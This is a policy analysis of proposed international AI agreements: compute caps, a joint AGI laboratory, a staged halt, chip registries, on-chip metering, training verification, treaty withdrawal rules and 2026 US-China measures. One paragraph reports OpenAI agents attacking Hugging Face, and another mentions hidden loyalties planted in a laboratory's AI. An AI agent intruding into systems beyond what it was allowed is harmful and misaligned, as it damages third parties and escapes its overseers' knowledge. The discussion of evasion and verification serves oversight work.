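In the mildest form of cooperation, states compare testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents. The United States and China have begun to build this kind of arrangement. Finke considers a stricter agreement, under which states would cap the computing power developers can use to train a model. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one joint laboratory be allowed to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely.

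| Design | Bargain | Inspector | Sanction | Does development continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards and incident notices | Each side tells the other about dangers | None | Loss of trust | Yes |
| Mutual limits | Each side gives up the largest training runs if the others do | Each other, or a treaty body | Trade sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council | Yes, under a cap |
| MAGIC | States give up their own advanced AI for a share of the joint laboratory's benefits | Signatories check one another | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Only in the joint laboratory, apart from narrow systems |
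| Staged halt | The United States and China both stop, and each can check the other | A technical body, plus each country's own verification | Sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project | Existing AI stays in use, but progress stops |

Incident notices take little effort and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead. Chinese officials might have mistaken the intrusion for an American military operation. The US government could have corrected them with a quick call, but it wouldn't have known the cause either, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

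A warning channel between governments depends on domestic reporting. Confidentiality rules could also block warnings. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to staff who need to know, so Congress should state that officials may pass a warning to a foreign government. No channel will help with deliberate attacks, since a government that uses AI to hack its rival won't announce it.

A cap on computing power would slow development rather than stop it, because developers would keep improving their data and methods. States would have to lower the cap regularly to keep capabilities from growing. Finke mentions a proposal to enforce the cap by giving the signatories digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop the others' training by withholding its key. Without such keys, the main thing holding a great power to the agreement would be its reputation.

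The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would replace the race to build AGI with a single project. Signatories would require cloud companies to block all other training runs above a set size. MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and redesign them to be provably safe. They would build more capable models only if they succeeded. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Companies could continue to develop narrow systems, such as those for fraud detection.

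Hausenloy and colleagues admit that one laboratory might find fewer ideas than many competing ones, and suggest a network of fewer than ten as an alternative. Openness to all members also conflicts with security, because every additional researcher could steal a model. A bigger problem is that whoever controlled the laboratory would control the world's only advanced AI, so a hidden loyalty planted there would be worse than one planted at any single company. Before building anything, the members would have to agree on who could give orders to the staff, but Hausenloy and colleagues say little about that.

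The full agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in most US frontier laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep making progress with small runs. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

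Any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at a realistic speed, would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. But a cheater who could link 100 groups of 16 chips over the internet would need only 18 days for the larger run, and the chips would cost around $50 million. Inspectors would therefore have to look for networks of small sites as well as for large sites.

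Scher and colleagues would build up to the halt in stages. Transparency is a sensible place to start, because states can report where their chips are before anyone agrees to stop using them. But the halt itself is very different from a law that lets development continue. It would mean giving up the American lead and the benefits of better AI, and they acknowledge that their proposal creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks the danger is real but manageable could support the early stages and oppose the halt.

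### What inspectors could check

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Few companies can make these chips, so tracking new ones is feasible, but governments would also have to find those already sold. Even if a registry missed only 1 percent of 5 million H100s, the 50,000 unregistered chips could perform a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

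Inspectors at a registered site could count the chips and check their use, which would require distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model for users). Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that reduce the need for visits. They also want challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site they suspect. Companies would worry about spies among the inspectors, and governments would worry even more about inspections of military data centers.

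Usage meters built into AI chips could reduce the need for inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Nvidia's chips already count their operations, but those counters are meant for debugging and an owner can reach them through the chip's software, so a state that wanted to cheat could probably falsify them.

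None of these methods shows what a developer trained. To prove that, the developer could regularly save copies of the model during training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. An inspector would then randomly pick some of the segments between copies, repeat the training and check whether the results matched the saved copies. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the segments, an inspector who repeated 60 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. This would confirm that the declared run was genuine, but a state would still need the registry to rule out secret runs.

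Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. In the table, "near-term" means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it shows | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing site exists | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
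| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now at cooperative sites; near-term against cheaters |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether the declared training took place | Among the least mature |

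The usable monitoring methods work best when nobody is trying to evade them. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose inspectors used it on 1,000 sites, 10 of which were secretly training a model, and it classified both kinds of site correctly 95 percent of the time. It would flag nine or ten of those 10 sites and about 50 others. Inspectors could reasonably visit the 60 or so flagged sites instead of all 1,000, but they could not impose sanctions based on a flag alone.

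Power monitoring can also miss smaller training runs. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes, and that level of use would be easy to hide in a city. A gigawatt data center uses thousands of times more, and infrared cameras on satellites can detect its heat.

Ansari reports estimates that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chip production might be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to require the meters. Governments should pay for this research now even if they don't intend to sign a treaty, because a later government that wants one won't be able to wait eight years.

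### Nuclear safeguards and the germ weapons treaty

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari recommends making hardware tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the seals used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state can break a seal on a container of nuclear material, but inspectors will see that it did.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, install cameras and seals, and report discrepancies, which the agency can refer to the UN Security Council. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA has since sought broader access to undeclared sites, and an AI treaty should include that access from the start.

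Governments accepted nuclear inspections partly because they feared nuclear war. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly saw at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to one. Few leaders talk about AI in those terms, so they may not yet accept foreign inspectors in their data centers.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets without reliably catching cheaters.

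AI resembles both nuclear and biological technology. Training a frontier model is like enriching uranium, because it takes a large site, a lot of power and equipment that few companies can make. Using a model is more like biological research, because a small laboratory can do it with ordinary equipment and the same work can be harmless or deadly. States could therefore verify a limit on large training runs, but a treaty against misusing finished models would depend mostly on trust. Such a treaty could still be worth signing, as the Biological Weapons Convention was, because it would give governments a legal basis for punishing any violations they discovered. But no state should reduce its defenses because a rival has signed it.

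### Ending an agreement without a rush

A state is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit will end. Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. These treaties mostly set rules for a single state that wants to leave.

The simplest way to end an agreement is on a fixed date, which everyone can verify. But companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend the last year buying chips and preparing huge training runs, then start them all at once. An agreement could instead end when experts decide that AI is safe enough, but governments may not want outside experts to make that decision. Experts and governments might also disagree about which risks matter most. A list of specific technical problems for researchers to solve would be clearer, though solving them might not make AI safe.

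Finke recommends combining these approaches. The limit would last for a fixed period. At the start, the signatories would set up an organization to specify, by the end of that period, the conditions for relaxing the limit. States would then raise it gradually. For example, raising the limit from 10^25 to 10^27 operations by doubling it every six months would take a little over three years. Developers would have time to test each generation of models, and states could stop raising the limit if one proved dangerous.

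A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. But four months might be too short for the other signatories if a member had secretly built its data center before announcing its withdrawal. Inspections should therefore continue throughout the notice period.

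The agreement should also specify what happens if a state gives notice and then changes its mind. In 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the withdrawal with one day left. When it decided to leave in 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. A better rule would cancel a suspended notice, so the state would have to give the full notice again.

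### What governments have agreed

The most important agreement so far dates from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. The governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither statement limits what anyone may build.

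| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | Both governments confirmed it, and held a first round in September |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments agreed to establish it |
| Exchange of testing methods | The US government expected it before the November summit |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | A US official announced that the leaders had agreed |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | The General Assembly adopted a resolution to establish them |
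| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it |

The first round of the AI dialogue between China and the United States was part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That got the dialogue started quickly, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt it. The two governments would do better to hold the dialogue separately from trade talks and include people who test AI models.

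The incident channel needs more detail before anyone can rely on it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments could start by agreeing to report any case in which a model enters a system in the other country without permission. They should also test the channel regularly, so that officials have used it and know whom to call before a crisis.

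Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" does not specify how much control a person must have, a question the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have yet to settle. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on safety, which is best treated as unconfirmed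 until one of the governments publishes a text.

Trump and Xi also disagree about global rules for AI. In Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi called for the United States and China to address security risks together and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Two-country deals therefore have better prospects than a UN treaty while Trump is president.

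In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. These give states a way to discuss evidence, but neither can inspect a company or bind a state. The panel could still help by giving smaller countries an assessment of the risks that doesn't come from the US government, the Chinese government or an AI company.

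China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be separate from the United Nations, though the World Internet Conference favors a system centered on the UN. The conference's report also criticizes export controls as a way for some countries to seek strategic advantage. Other governments may suspect that China wants a new organization so it can shape the rules, much as China suspects that American safety rules are meant to hold it back.

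Export controls may be the hardest issue to settle. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new American restrictions on AI chips as a threat to the truce between the United States and China. The restrictions also make verification harder. If a Chinese company acquired chips in violation of the controls, China has a strong reason to leave them out of a registry, but those are the chips inspectors would most need to count. The United States could offer to sell a limited number of chips for use only in monitored data centers, and agree not to penalize companies for older chips they declare. China would get computing power legally, and the United States would know much more about where it was.
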